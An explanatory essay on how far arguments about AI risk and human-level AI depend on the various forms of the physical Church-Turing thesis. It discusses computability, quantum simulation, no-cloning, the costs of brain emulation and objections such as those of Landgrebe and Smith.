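# Which AI risk arguments depend on the physical Church-Turing thesis

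## What the physical Church-Turing thesis says

The physical Church-Turing thesis is roughly the claim that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could do anything a physical process can do. It descends from a 1936 thesis in mathematical logic, and physicists and philosophers have since proposed several versions, some far stronger than others. Writers on the risks of advanced AI often rely on one of these versions without naming it. They reason that the brain is a physical object, that computers can simulate physical objects, and that computers can therefore do what brains do. How much physics this reasoning assumes depends on which version it uses.

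### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has a tape, divided into squares and as long as it needs to be, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. A finite table of rules governs the head. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and it fixes the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine stops when no rule applies. Turing showed that a single machine of this kind, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other. It reads the other machine's table from its own tape and follows it step by step. A laptop is essentially a universal Turing machine with a limited tape.

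A function here pairs each input with exactly one output, where inputs and outputs are whole numbers or finite strings of symbols. A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine can calculate each of its values in finitely many steps. Multiplication is Turing-computable, but most functions are not. Every Turing machine has a finite table, so all Turing machines fit on one numbered list. The functions whose value at each whole number is 0 or 1 do not fit on such a list, because any list of them omits the function whose value at each number n is the opposite of the nth listed function's value at n.

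The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. Suppose a program H always outputs the correct answer in finite time, for every program and every input. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine whether P would halt if given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D in either case, so no such H exists.

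The proof shows that no single program can be right about every case. Programmers can still settle many particular cases, and the proof does not apply to machines with a fixed amount of memory. A machine with N bits of memory has at most 2^N configurations, so after that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier configuration, in which case it will loop forever.

Writers usually credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many passages that do so. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Turing never formulated the problem, which originated with the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s. A device that solved the halting problem, or computed any other function that Turing machines cannot, would be performing hypercomputation.

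### The thesis of 1936

In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, working independently, wanted to show that no method could decide which formulas of a basic system of logic are provable. To do this, they needed a precise definition of "method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for such a method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a human being could carry it out with paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything an idealised person can calculate in this way.

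The evidence for the original Church-Turing thesis is very good. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several different definitions of calculability, which all turned out to define the same functions. Nobody has found a counterexample. Turing also argued directly from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time and has finitely many relevant states of mind. A Turing machine can copy every step of anyone working within those limits.

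But all of this evidence is about people. Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out in 1980 that a machine with many parts working in parallel can print any number of symbols at once, so Turing's argument does not apply to it. The agreement between the definitions is not evidence about machines either, because they were all attempts to define the same human activity. The evidence for the 1936 thesis therefore does not support claims about chips, brains or black holes.

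### From clerks to physical systems

Two physicists made the claims about physics in 1985. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) expected universal computers to be able to simulate any physical system. Wolfram wrote that this would be so if information has a finite density and travels at a finite rate through a space with finitely many dimensions. Under those conditions, what happens in a small region over the next moment depends on a finite amount of data. Wolfram also warned that many systems are "computationally irreducible", which means that no calculation reaches the outcome faster than following the system through each step.

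Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, set a stricter standard. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program turns it into a black box that no experiment could distinguish from the system. When the two are prepared in corresponding ways and corresponding quantities are measured, the results have the same probabilities. Deutsch's principle is that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system.

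As Deutsch noted, Turing machines fail this test if classical physics is true. A classical particle can be anywhere along a continuous line, so it has uncountably many possible states, while a Turing machine can start from only countably many finite inputs. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it passes the test. Most later authors instead require only simulation to any chosen accuracy. A weather model simulates the weather in this approximate sense, which is enough for arguments about AI because they don't depend on exact physical quantities, such as the exact position of an ion.

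Deutsch regarded the principle as empirical, with the same standing as the conservation of energy. It is logically possible for a physical device to compute a function that no Turing machine computes. It is also logically possible that nothing could add, and electronic calculators are possible because the laws of physics happen to allow physical models of arithmetic.

### The modest, bold and total forms

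By 2011, many different claims were called the physical Church–Turing thesis. The philosopher Piccinini (2011) sorted them into modest and bold forms in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*. The modest form is that every function a physical computing device computes is Turing-computable. The bold form is that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system, whether or not it is a computing device, to any chosen accuracy.

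Much then depends on what counts as a computing device. Piccinini proposed that a process counts only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the desired values of a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists what this requires. Users must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error, choose the input, and repeat the run. A rule that someone can state independently of the process must link outputs to inputs. It must also be possible to build the device, and the device must not break down before it finishes.

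Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, added a third form to these two, which they call "super-bold" and this report calls the total form. According to this form, a Turing machine can answer every physical question about any physical system's behaviour, including questions with no time limit. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, give as examples whether the solar system is stable and whether a given motion is periodic.

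The total form entails the bold form, because a machine that can calculate every aspect of a system's behaviour can calculate its state at each moment. The bold form also entails the modest form. If the bold form is true, a Turing machine can simulate any device that computes a function, on any input, closely enough to determine which of the device's possible outputs appears. The Turing machine can therefore compute the same function.

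Neither entailment holds in reverse. If physics allowed a wave whose motion no program could track, the bold form would be false, but the modest form would still hold as long as nobody could use the wave as a computer.

A universal Turing machine built of metal, with a tape that its owner extends whenever it runs short, would satisfy the bold form of the thesis but not the total form. Another Turing machine could easily simulate it step by step for any length of time, because every movement of the head follows from the machine's table. But no program can work out, for every starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. This is the halting problem, applied to the motion of a physical object.

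*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) shows that the motion of a single particle in a suitable three-dimensional potential, or landscape of forces, is equivalent to a Turing machine. Virtually all questions about the particle's long-term future are therefore undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting point exactly. Like a Turing machine's endless tape, the particle is an idealisation, because the exact digits of its position have to hold the contents of an unlimited tape.

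I would draw only a limited lesson from undecidability, which arises here when a question asks whether something will ever happen. The bold form covers the question "Where will the particle be in an hour, to the nearest millimetre?" but not "Will it ever enter this region?" If the system has a fixed amount of memory, even the second kind of question is decidable, though finding the answer may take an extremely long time.

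### Randomness

Chance raises a different problem for the total form. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays. Suppose a detector runs forever beside a sample that never runs down, writing 1 for every second in which it registers a decay and 0 for every other second. Any finite stretch of this record is Turing-computable, since a program can contain it as a list. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physical computation argues that, with probability one, no program prints the endless record. There are only countably many programs, each prints at most one endless sequence, and the probability that the record matches any given sequence forever is zero. The probability that it matches at least one of these countably many sequences is therefore also zero.

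Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the total form is false if physical systems can produce random digits without limit. The bold form also faces a problem if "simulate" means reproducing the exact digits the detector wrote. The modest form is unaffected, because nobody can set the sample to an input or repeat a run, so the process computes no function.

The repair is to restate the thesis for a probabilistic Turing machine, which may toss a fair coin at any step. The machine must match the probabilities of a system's possible outcomes to any chosen accuracy, but it need not predict which outcome will occur. This loses little of practical interest. For example, a simulation of a fair die must give each face the right probability, but need not reproduce the rolls of a particular die.

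The halting problem remains an obstacle to the total form even if programs can toss coins. Suppose a coin-tossing program could answer each case of the halting problem correctly with probability above one half. An ordinary program could then run it on longer and longer sequences of tosses until sequences with a combined probability above one half had led to the same answer, and report that answer. This would solve the halting problem without coin tosses, which is impossible.

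### What simulation costs

None of the forms so far limits time, so a Turing machine that needs a trillion years to produce an answer still computes it. Computer scientists therefore have a further thesis, the efficient form, that a classical computer given random bits can simulate any physically realisable computation with at most polynomial slowdown. If the original computation takes T steps, the simulation takes at most about T^k steps, for some fixed k. For T = 100 and k = 3, that is a million steps, whereas an exponential slowdown to 2^T steps would mean about 10^30 steps.

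The efficient form entails the modest form, since any computation that a classical computer can simulate quickly is a computation it can simulate. The efficient form does not entail the bold form, because it covers only computations, not other physical processes.

Quantum computers are the main challenge to the efficient form of the thesis. Shor's algorithm finds the prime factors of a number in polynomial time on a quantum computer, far faster than the best classical method known when Copeland and Shagrir wrote. They call the algorithm a potential counterexample and report a dispute over whether the quantum computer it requires is a physically reasonable machine. The quantum version of the efficient form avoids this dispute by replacing the classical computer with a quantum one.

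Quantum computers do not threaten the modest form, because Deutsch showed that the universal quantum computer computes the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine. A classical machine can always keep track of a quantum computer's state, but a general state of n quantum bits takes 2^n numbers to write down. That is about 10^15 numbers for 50 quantum bits, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

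Even the efficient form of the thesis does not guarantee that a simulation is practical. If simulating a process of T steps takes T^3 steps, then simulating a billion-step process takes 10^27 steps, which would take more than thirty years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. Polynomial slowdown also permits a constant multiplier of any size, and proving that a suitable program exists does not provide the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, how closely a computer can approximate a real system depends on the system's dynamics, how much people know about it, the simplifications and numerical methods they choose, and the time, speed and memory they have.

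Affordable simulation is the practical claim that people can build and pay for hardware able to simulate the system that matters. No other thesis in this section implies it. It also does not require those theses to hold for every physical system, because it concerns one system at a time. A noncomputable process near a black hole, for example, would not make a brain simulation any less faithful or more expensive.

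### How to audit an argument

In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir (2020) class the modest, bold and total forms of the thesis as open empirical hypotheses. An AI risk argument that depends on one of these forms therefore takes on some of its uncertainty. The table pairs each claim with the kind of premise that depends on it.

| Claim | A premise that depends on it |
|---|---|
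| Modest form | No machine, however advanced, will compute what a Turing machine cannot. |
| Bold form | Software could in principle reproduce what any physical system does. |
| Total form | A computer could in principle answer any question about a system's future, however distant. |
| Efficient form | A classical computer could match any other computing device without an exponential rise in cost. |
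| Affordable simulation | People will be able to build and pay for the simulation. |

The first step of the audit is to write out an argument's premises, including the unstated ones. The argument about brains from the start of this section has three premises: brains produce intelligent behaviour, brains are finite physical systems, and a computer can simulate every finite physical system. The conclusion is that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. The third premise is the bold form of the thesis.

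The next step is to find the weakest claim that would still support the conclusion. The bold form is much stronger than this argument needs. It covers every finite system in the universe, so a single exception would refute it, but the conclusion requires only that a computer can simulate brains closely enough to reproduce their intelligent behaviour. If the conclusion were that such software will be on sale within twenty years, a claim about computability in principle would not be enough, and the argument would also need simulation to be affordable by then.

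The last step is to suppose that this weakest claim is false and check whether the conclusion still has support. Sometimes it has none, but sometimes the performance of existing machines already supports it, or engineers could build the problematic process into a new kind of machine instead of simulating it.

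## Four ways a brain could escape ordinary simulation

The argument from brains to computers requires that a computer can simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its intelligent behaviour. Four suppositions about the brain would cast doubt on this, and each would contradict a different claim.

| Case | Supposition | What it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Noncomputable-brain case | Human thought relies on a process no Turing machine can simulate. | The bold form, and also the modest form if people could use the process as a computer |
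| Quantum-speed-up case | The brain does quantum computation which classical computers can reproduce only at exponential cost. | The efficient form, in its classical version |
| Uncopyable-brain case | A person's behaviour depends on quantum states that nobody can measure or copy without disturbing them. | None of the forms, but the assumption that someone can find out which state to simulate |
| Fine-detail case | The brain is computable and classical, but a simulation must include very small physical detail. | Affordable simulation only |

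### Oracles and noncomputable brains

Turing's 1938 doctoral dissertation introduced oracles, the standard tool for reasoning about noncomputable processes. An oracle is an imagined component that answers a fixed class of questions in one step, whether or not they are computable. An ordinary machine connected to one can ask it a question and continue with the answer. Turing did not say how an oracle might work, except that it could not be a machine. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine can determine whether any ordinary program stops. It cannot do so for every program that uses the same oracle, because the contradiction that rules out an ordinary halting program also applies to programs with the oracle.

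Mathematicians have since described many kinds of hypercomputation. *Hypercomputation*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2002), surveys ten, including machines with infinitely many internal states and machines that speed up so sharply that they finish infinitely many steps in finite time. The original Church-Turing thesis does not rule any of these out, but Ord credits the philosopher Jack Copeland with documenting that many prominent authors had assumed it did.

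A process can be noncomputable without being useful for computing anything. Ord's example is a rod of some mineral, in a universe where people can measure lengths to any precision. Suppose no program prints the digits of the rod's length. Measuring the rod is then a noncomputable process, but if people know nothing else about the length, they can't use its digits to answer any mathematical question. If every rod of that mineral had the same length, however, measuring one would help people simulate the others.

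If a brain contained a useless process of this kind, the bold form would be false but the modest form could still be true. If someone could reliably answer any halting question on demand, both forms would be false.

### Finite lives and stored tables

The noncomputable-brain case is much less threatening than it sounds, because people live for a finite time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a conversation between two people, A and B, that ends before they have exchanged 10^20 bits. A table could list every possible partial history of the conversation, along with B's next reply to each. The table is finite, so a Turing machine could store it and look up each reply. If B's replies are partly random, the table can list probabilities instead. A machine with the right table would therefore match B's side of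 the conversation, even if B's brain contained an oracle.

The same reasoning applies to everything a person sees, hears and does in a lifetime, provided that finitely many bits can record it closely enough. It does not show that the bold form is true, because that form requires a program that works for any length of time, and a table that covers eighty years has no entries for the eighty-first. But no AI system has to match a person indefinitely, and a suitable program exists for any finite period.

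The table is useless in practice because it would be too large and nobody would know how to fill in the entries. Even a 300-bit history, which is fewer than forty characters of plain text, has 2^300 possible versions. That is about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematical insight is not computable. He replied to a similar objection by saying that a computer might produce the right outputs by chance, without understanding, but that the odds against this are enormous. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Penrose thereby gives up the claim that people can pass some behavioural test that no computer can. Aaronson suggests that Penrose would do better to argue that any program able to hold a human conversation needs resources that grow exponentially with the conversation's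 length. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson a variant in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources.

Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for the claim about computing resources, but it is at least the right kind of claim. A noncomputable brain would be an obstacle to AI only if no program short enough to store, fast enough to run and possible to find gave the same behaviour, and that could also be true of a computable brain.

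### Deciding halting with 41 bits

The halting problem shows that storage, search and speed are separate issues. If every string of up to 40 bits counts as a program in some fixed language, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^40 = 2^41 − 1 programs, or about 2.2 trillion. A table with one bit per program, recording whether it ever halts, would take up about 275 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk.

There is a far shorter description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin pointed out in *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003) that the answers to N halting questions contain only about log₂ N bits of information, because knowing how many of the N programs halt is enough to work out which ones do. In this example that number is between 0 and 2^41 − 1, so it fits in 41 bits.

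To use the number, a computer runs all the programs in parallel, one step of each at a time, and counts those that have halted. When the count reaches that number, the programs still running will never halt. A short piece of software containing the right 41 bits therefore answers all 2.2 trillion questions correctly.

The first difficulty is finding the right 41 bits, because trying all the candidates, though there are only 2^41, does not reveal which one is correct. If the candidate is too high, the computer waits forever for another program to halt, and if it is too low, the computer stops early and wrongly classifies some slow programs as never halting.

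Even with the right number, the computer must wait for the slowest program that halts. The wait depends on the programming language. The busy beaver number for n states is the most steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting, if its tape contains only 0s and 1s and starts with all 0s. Quanta Magazine (2025) lists the first five as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (John Tromp, 2026) encodes these machines in binary, using exactly 40 bits for a four-state machine. In that language, every 40-bit machine that halts does so within 107 steps.

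Slightly longer programs can run for far more steps. A six-state machine takes 60 bits in Tromp's encoding, and one such machine runs for more steps than anyone could write out in ordinary digits. In the lambda calculus, a more compact language that Church devised, a 49-bit program produces a number larger than Graham's number, which is famous for its size. The wait for 40-bit programs to finish could therefore be negligible in one language and astronomically long in another.

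No language avoids the problem as programs get longer. If a computable function gave an upper limit on the wait, a computer could solve the halting problem by running each program up to the limit and concluding that any still running would never halt. Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* (2004) makes a similar point about the halting probability, the chance that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. Its first N bits determine which programs of up to N bits halt. A computer can approach the probability from below, but the time it needs to get the first N bits right grows faster than any computable function of N.

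So if someone had a halting oracle in their head, a program with the right stored number could match all their answers about programs of up to 40 bits. The person's advantage would be that they could answer quickly about longer programs and wouldn't need anyone to supply the number.

### What a quantum speed-up would change

In the quantum-speed-up case, a Turing machine can compute everything the brain does, but a classical computer needs exponentially longer than the brain. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, with a number called an amplitude attached to each. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits.

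A classical computer can simulate the qubits by storing these amplitudes and updating them after each operation. To produce an output, it squares the size of each amplitude to get the probability of the corresponding string, then picks a string at random with those probabilities. Every step is ordinary arithmetic that a Turing machine with random bits can carry out to any chosen accuracy, so quantum computers do not perform hypercomputation.

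The cost of storing a general state rises very quickly:

- 50 qubits have 2^50 amplitudes, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 18 petabytes, which is 18 million gigabytes.
- 60 qubits need 1,024 times as much storage, or about 18 billion gigabytes.
- 300 qubits have about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, roughly twenty billion for every atom in the observable universe.

A simulation does not have to store all the amplitudes at once. It can calculate the probability of an output by adding up contributions one at a time, which takes little memory but, in general, still takes exponential time. Many quantum states can also be described with far fewer numbers. If the qubits are independent of one another, each needs only two amplitudes, so 300 qubits need only 600 numbers. This case therefore requires the brain to use quantum effects in a computation that has no classical shortcut,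 and the presence of those effects alone would not be enough.

If the brain used quantum computation that was exponentially slow to simulate on a classical computer, the classical version of the efficient form would be false, but the modest and bold forms would be unaffected. The quantum version would also survive, since a large enough quantum computer could run the simulation without the exponential slowdown. In practice, AI would need different hardware. A quantum computer in a laboratory could also refute the classical version of the efficient form, but that would not be evidence about how brains work.

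### No-cloning and Aaronson's proposal

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody can simulate a particular brain without knowing what state it is in. Quantum mechanics limits how much anyone can learn about that state. Measuring a qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and generally destroys the original amplitudes. Measuring many copies of the qubit would reveal more, but the no-cloning theorem shows that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

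The proof is short. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Now give it a qubit with amplitude a for 0 and amplitude b for 1. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the result for a combination is the same combination of the separate results. The machine must therefore produce

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

But two independent copies of the original qubit would be

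(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The two results can match only if a or b is zero, which means the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. The theorem does not prevent copying classical information or preparing a known quantum state any number of times.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) used the no-cloning theorem to explore whether a machine could scan a person without harming them and then predict their choices. The theorem alone does not make this impossible, because a simulation only has to match the probabilities of what a person might do. If unknown quantum states only added random noise with a known distribution to the brain, a scanner could ignore them and a simulation could generate equivalent noise.

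The proposal therefore relies on a stronger kind of uncertainty, which Aaronson calls Knightian after the economist Frank Knight. This is uncertainty to which nobody can attach reliable probabilities. A "freebit" is a qubit that is uncertain in this way. For freebits to make people unpredictable, several conditions must hold:

- Some qubits must have been in such states since the early universe, with no law that fixes the states or their probabilities.
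- These qubits must reach the brain without leaving a record elsewhere that a predictor could read.
- The brain must amplify them. A freebit might, for example, affect whether a channel in a nerve cell opens, and this small difference might grow until it changes a decision.

Aaronson remains sceptical of the whole picture and discusses several objections to it. One is that people are already fairly predictable, as advertisers know, but the proposal requires only that some choices escape prediction. Another is that the weather might amplify freebits just as well as a brain, and nobody thinks that a storm has free will. Aaronson answers that this kind of unpredictability may be necessary for free will but not sufficient. A third objection, from cosmology, is that the early universe was so hot that its state must have been random. Aaronson replies that the early universe had low entropy, meaning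 it was highly ordered in at least some respects, so its state cannot have been completely random.

Another objection involves an ordinary computer running an AI program that takes some of its input from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil amplifies freebits, the AI becomes unpredictable too, but it seems absurd to say that this makes the AI free. If the AI differs from a brain here, it must be because an engineer could remove the gerbil and leave the AI's reasoning intact, whereas in a brain the same parts might do both the amplifying and the thinking. That is a claim about how brains work, and the no-cloning theorem doesn't support it.

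Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that a computer could still predict most of a person's decisions if the mind is mostly classical. The proposal's practical importance therefore depends on how much of our behaviour the uncopyable states affect.

Even if all its conditions hold, the proposal would prevent people from copying or predicting a particular person but would not prevent a computer from passing the Turing test, as Aaronson notes when comparing it with Penrose's views. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a program and a human being and tries to tell them apart. The bold form would also still be true, because a Turing machine could calculate the probabilities of what happens next from any specified starting state, even though nobody could find out which starting state belongs to a given person.

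### When the details are too expensive

In the fine-detail case, a simulation would have to follow very small parts of the brain over very short intervals, which could take far too much computation. This could be true even if the brain is classical and computable and a scanner could measure everything that matters.

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* puts the brain at about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times per simulated second, at ten operations per update, would need a machine that performs roughly 10^18 operations a second to run as fast as a living brain.

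If the simulation has to follow every atom, it needs far more computation. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, and simulations of moving atoms typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), so each second of brain activity requires about 10^41 updates. Even at one operation per update, the same machine would need 10^23 seconds, or about three million billion years, which is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

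This calculation is consistent with the efficient form. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of atoms and the length of time simulated, so there is no exponential slowdown. The simulation is infeasible only because the numbers are so large.

Chaos can make simulation harder. If small differences in a brain's state grow tenfold every second, then each further second of accurate prediction requires about one more correct digit in the starting data. But this matters only for predicting exactly what one brain will do. A simulation that drifts from the original could still think equally well, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms that never happen.

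The fine-detail case therefore depends on the detail affecting what the brain can do, not just which of many similar things it does next. If the small-scale activity averages out, a much coarser model will be enough. Even if no coarser model of the brain works, a program with a completely different design might produce the same intelligent behaviour with less computation.

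## Substrate independence

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind could be made of materials other than living tissue. Computer programs have a similar property. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, traces the idea to the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1985 that essentially the same formal system can exist in many different media. A game of chess, for example, is the same game whether the players use wooden pieces, a screen or the post. A corkscrew, however, must be made of something rigid enough to pull out a cork. People disagree about whether thinking is more like chess, which can be played in many media, or more like pulling a cork, which requires a material with particular physical properties.

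### The argument from physics

In a 2025 address at the University of Toronto, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a very short argument for substrate independence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, Sutskever called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things. A full version of the argument has more steps:

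1. The brain is a finite physical system, and its activity produces intelligent behaviour.
2. A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
3. Therefore, some program would behave as intelligently as a person.
4. People can find such a program by obtaining a good enough model of the brain.
5. People can build and pay for a computer that runs the program fast enough to be useful.
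6. Therefore, people can build a computer that does what a brain does.

Step 2 is the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. Even if true, it supports only step 3, that a suitable program exists. Step 4 concerns what scientists can find out, and step 5 concerns whether available resources are enough to run the simulation. Short versions of the argument usually leave out steps 4 and 5.

Sutskever's wording suggests a different route to step 3. If the brain is a computer, the modest form is enough, because a Turing machine can then compute whatever function the brain computes. But someone would first have to show that the brain is a computer. Piccinini (2007) points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the modest form cannot settle this for brains any more than it can for the weather.

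The bold form avoids the problem by covering all physical systems, but that means it applies to stomachs as much as to brains. Piccinini calls this a Pyrrhic victory for anyone who wants computation to explain what is special about thought. It matters little for arguments about AI risk, which depend on a machine behaving intelligently and not on a theory of why people do.

Substrate independence could be true even if the bold form is false. If brains relied on a noncomputable process, no digital computer could simulate them, but engineers might still be able to reproduce the process in silicon or some other material.

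### The Church-Turing fallacy

The bold form is an open hypothesis about physics, whereas the original thesis of 1936 has very strong support. Resting the argument on the original thesis for that reason is a mistake, which the philosopher Jack Copeland named the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini defines it as supposing that the mind is computational, or at least that Turing machines can simulate mental capacities, because the mind is a mechanism and the Church-Turing thesis (or some result of Church's or Turing's) is true. Pigliucci (2013) complains that some defenders of computational theories of mind use the thesis to suggest that mathematics has proved them right.

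The original thesis covers only what a person could calculate by following rules, so it does not show that anything else the brain does can be calculated that way. One of Piccinini's examples of the fallacy is a 1990 article in which the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". The halting problem is a counterexample, because "output 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't" is a definite rule that no standard computer can apply correctly to every program.

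Piccinini once appeared to commit the Church-Turing fallacy in print because of an editing error. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini explains that an encyclopedia entry on AI originally said that if the Church-Turing thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation until they run out of memory. It added that if the thesis is correct and mental processes are computations, computers can reproduce mental processes. The published version merged these statements and left out the condition that mental processes are computations, so the thesis alone seemed to imply that computers can reproduce them.

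In 2012, during the debate about superintelligent machines, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues pointed out that human-level AI would not be certain if people processed information in ways that Turing machines cannot. The futurist Michael Anissimov replied that cognitive scientists almost universally regard intelligence as a collection of "fuzzy algorithms". He combined this with the Church-Turing thesis to conclude that standard Turing machines can compute intelligence.

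Unlike the misprinted encyclopedia entry, Anissimov's reply includes a premise about the mind, but its validity depends on what "fuzzy algorithms" means. If it means any orderly process in the brain, the original thesis does not apply and the reply commits the fallacy. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that every mental routine that contributes to intelligence is an effective procedure, the kind of pencil-and-paper method that the original thesis covers. However, this premise is a very strong claim about psychology, and it simply denies the possibility that Bringsjord and colleagues raised.

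Philosophers have tried to establish such a premise without evidence from neuroscience. Judson Webb argued in 1980 that people have only finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many states of their surroundings. Piccinini replies that Turing's reasons for accepting such limits apply to a clerk doing a calculation, who must not confuse one step with another, but not to everything a brain does. Neuroscientists often describe neurons with continuously varying quantities.

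Daniel Dennett argued from what an explanation of intelligence requires. A theory that appeals to a smaller intelligent agent in the head leaves intelligence unexplained, so the theory's most basic steps must require no intelligence. Dennett concluded that these are steps "any fool can do", and that a Turing machine can therefore do them too. Piccinini accepts this for theories that describe the mind as following procedures. But a theory can also explain a capacity by describing parts and how they interact. For example, a chemical reaction at a synapse requires no intelligence, but it doesn't carry out instructions.

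A better repair is to drop the original thesis and assume only that a Turing machine can simulate brains closely enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour. Evidence about brains can support or undermine this assumption. Anissimov also appealed to such evidence, saying that decades of cognitive science and a preference for simpler theories favour a computable brain. This argument is reasonable and doesn't need the Church-Turing thesis.

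### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches general human intelligence, is impossible. They consider a version of the argument from physics that uses Deutsch's principle. A closed quantum system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, including the interactions between its particles. If the brain is such a system, a universal quantum computer could simulate it as precisely as anyone wanted. Landgrebe and Smith have three objections to this.

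The argument from physics does not prove that human-level AI is possible, because Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Some also object that physics provides only incomplete models of nature. But the lack of a general proof is no reason to think that brains are an exception to the principle.

Landgrebe and Smith mainly object that nobody can obtain the model. To use the equation, scientists would need to know H and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they are not claiming the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if people knew them. They are objecting to step 4 of the argument, and their objection would stand even if the bold form of the thesis were true.

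The objection is convincing against a particle-by-particle copy of someone's brain. Even if each particle had only two possible states, a general quantum state of 10^26 particles would have 2^(10^26) amplitudes, a number with about 3 × 10^25 digits. But an intelligent machine doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Rapaport (2023) made this reply to a book by Landgrebe and Smith in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AI system only has to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport adds that all models leave things out, and that people manage with incomplete models of the world.

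Rapaport also argues that the book shows at most that current mathematics cannot model the brain. To show that no future mathematics could do so, Landgrebe and Smith would need something like the proof that no program solves the halting problem, and they do not have one. Their objection still raises a serious practical difficulty for whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's behaviour in software by simulating its parts. Even a much coarser model needs accurate measurements, and someone has to work out which details matter.

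The remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This objection relies on the concept of an ergodic process, in which the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often has their money multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake is worth about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 52 cents.

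Landgrebe and Smith say that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so past data are a poor guide to the future. A simulated brain would follow only one of many possible paths and wouldn't help forecast the others. But a living brain also follows only one path, and people aren't reliable forecasters either. Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. A simulation that received the same inputs as a brain and responded in the same way would have this ability too.

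None of these objections would show that human-level AI is impossible, because developers do not have to model a brain. They can train a system on data, as they do with today's language models. Landgrebe and Smith also try to rule this out. Training reduces a system's average error on a set of examples, and statistical theory guarantees similar performance on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. They argue that in a non-ergodic world, new cases never come from the same distribution.

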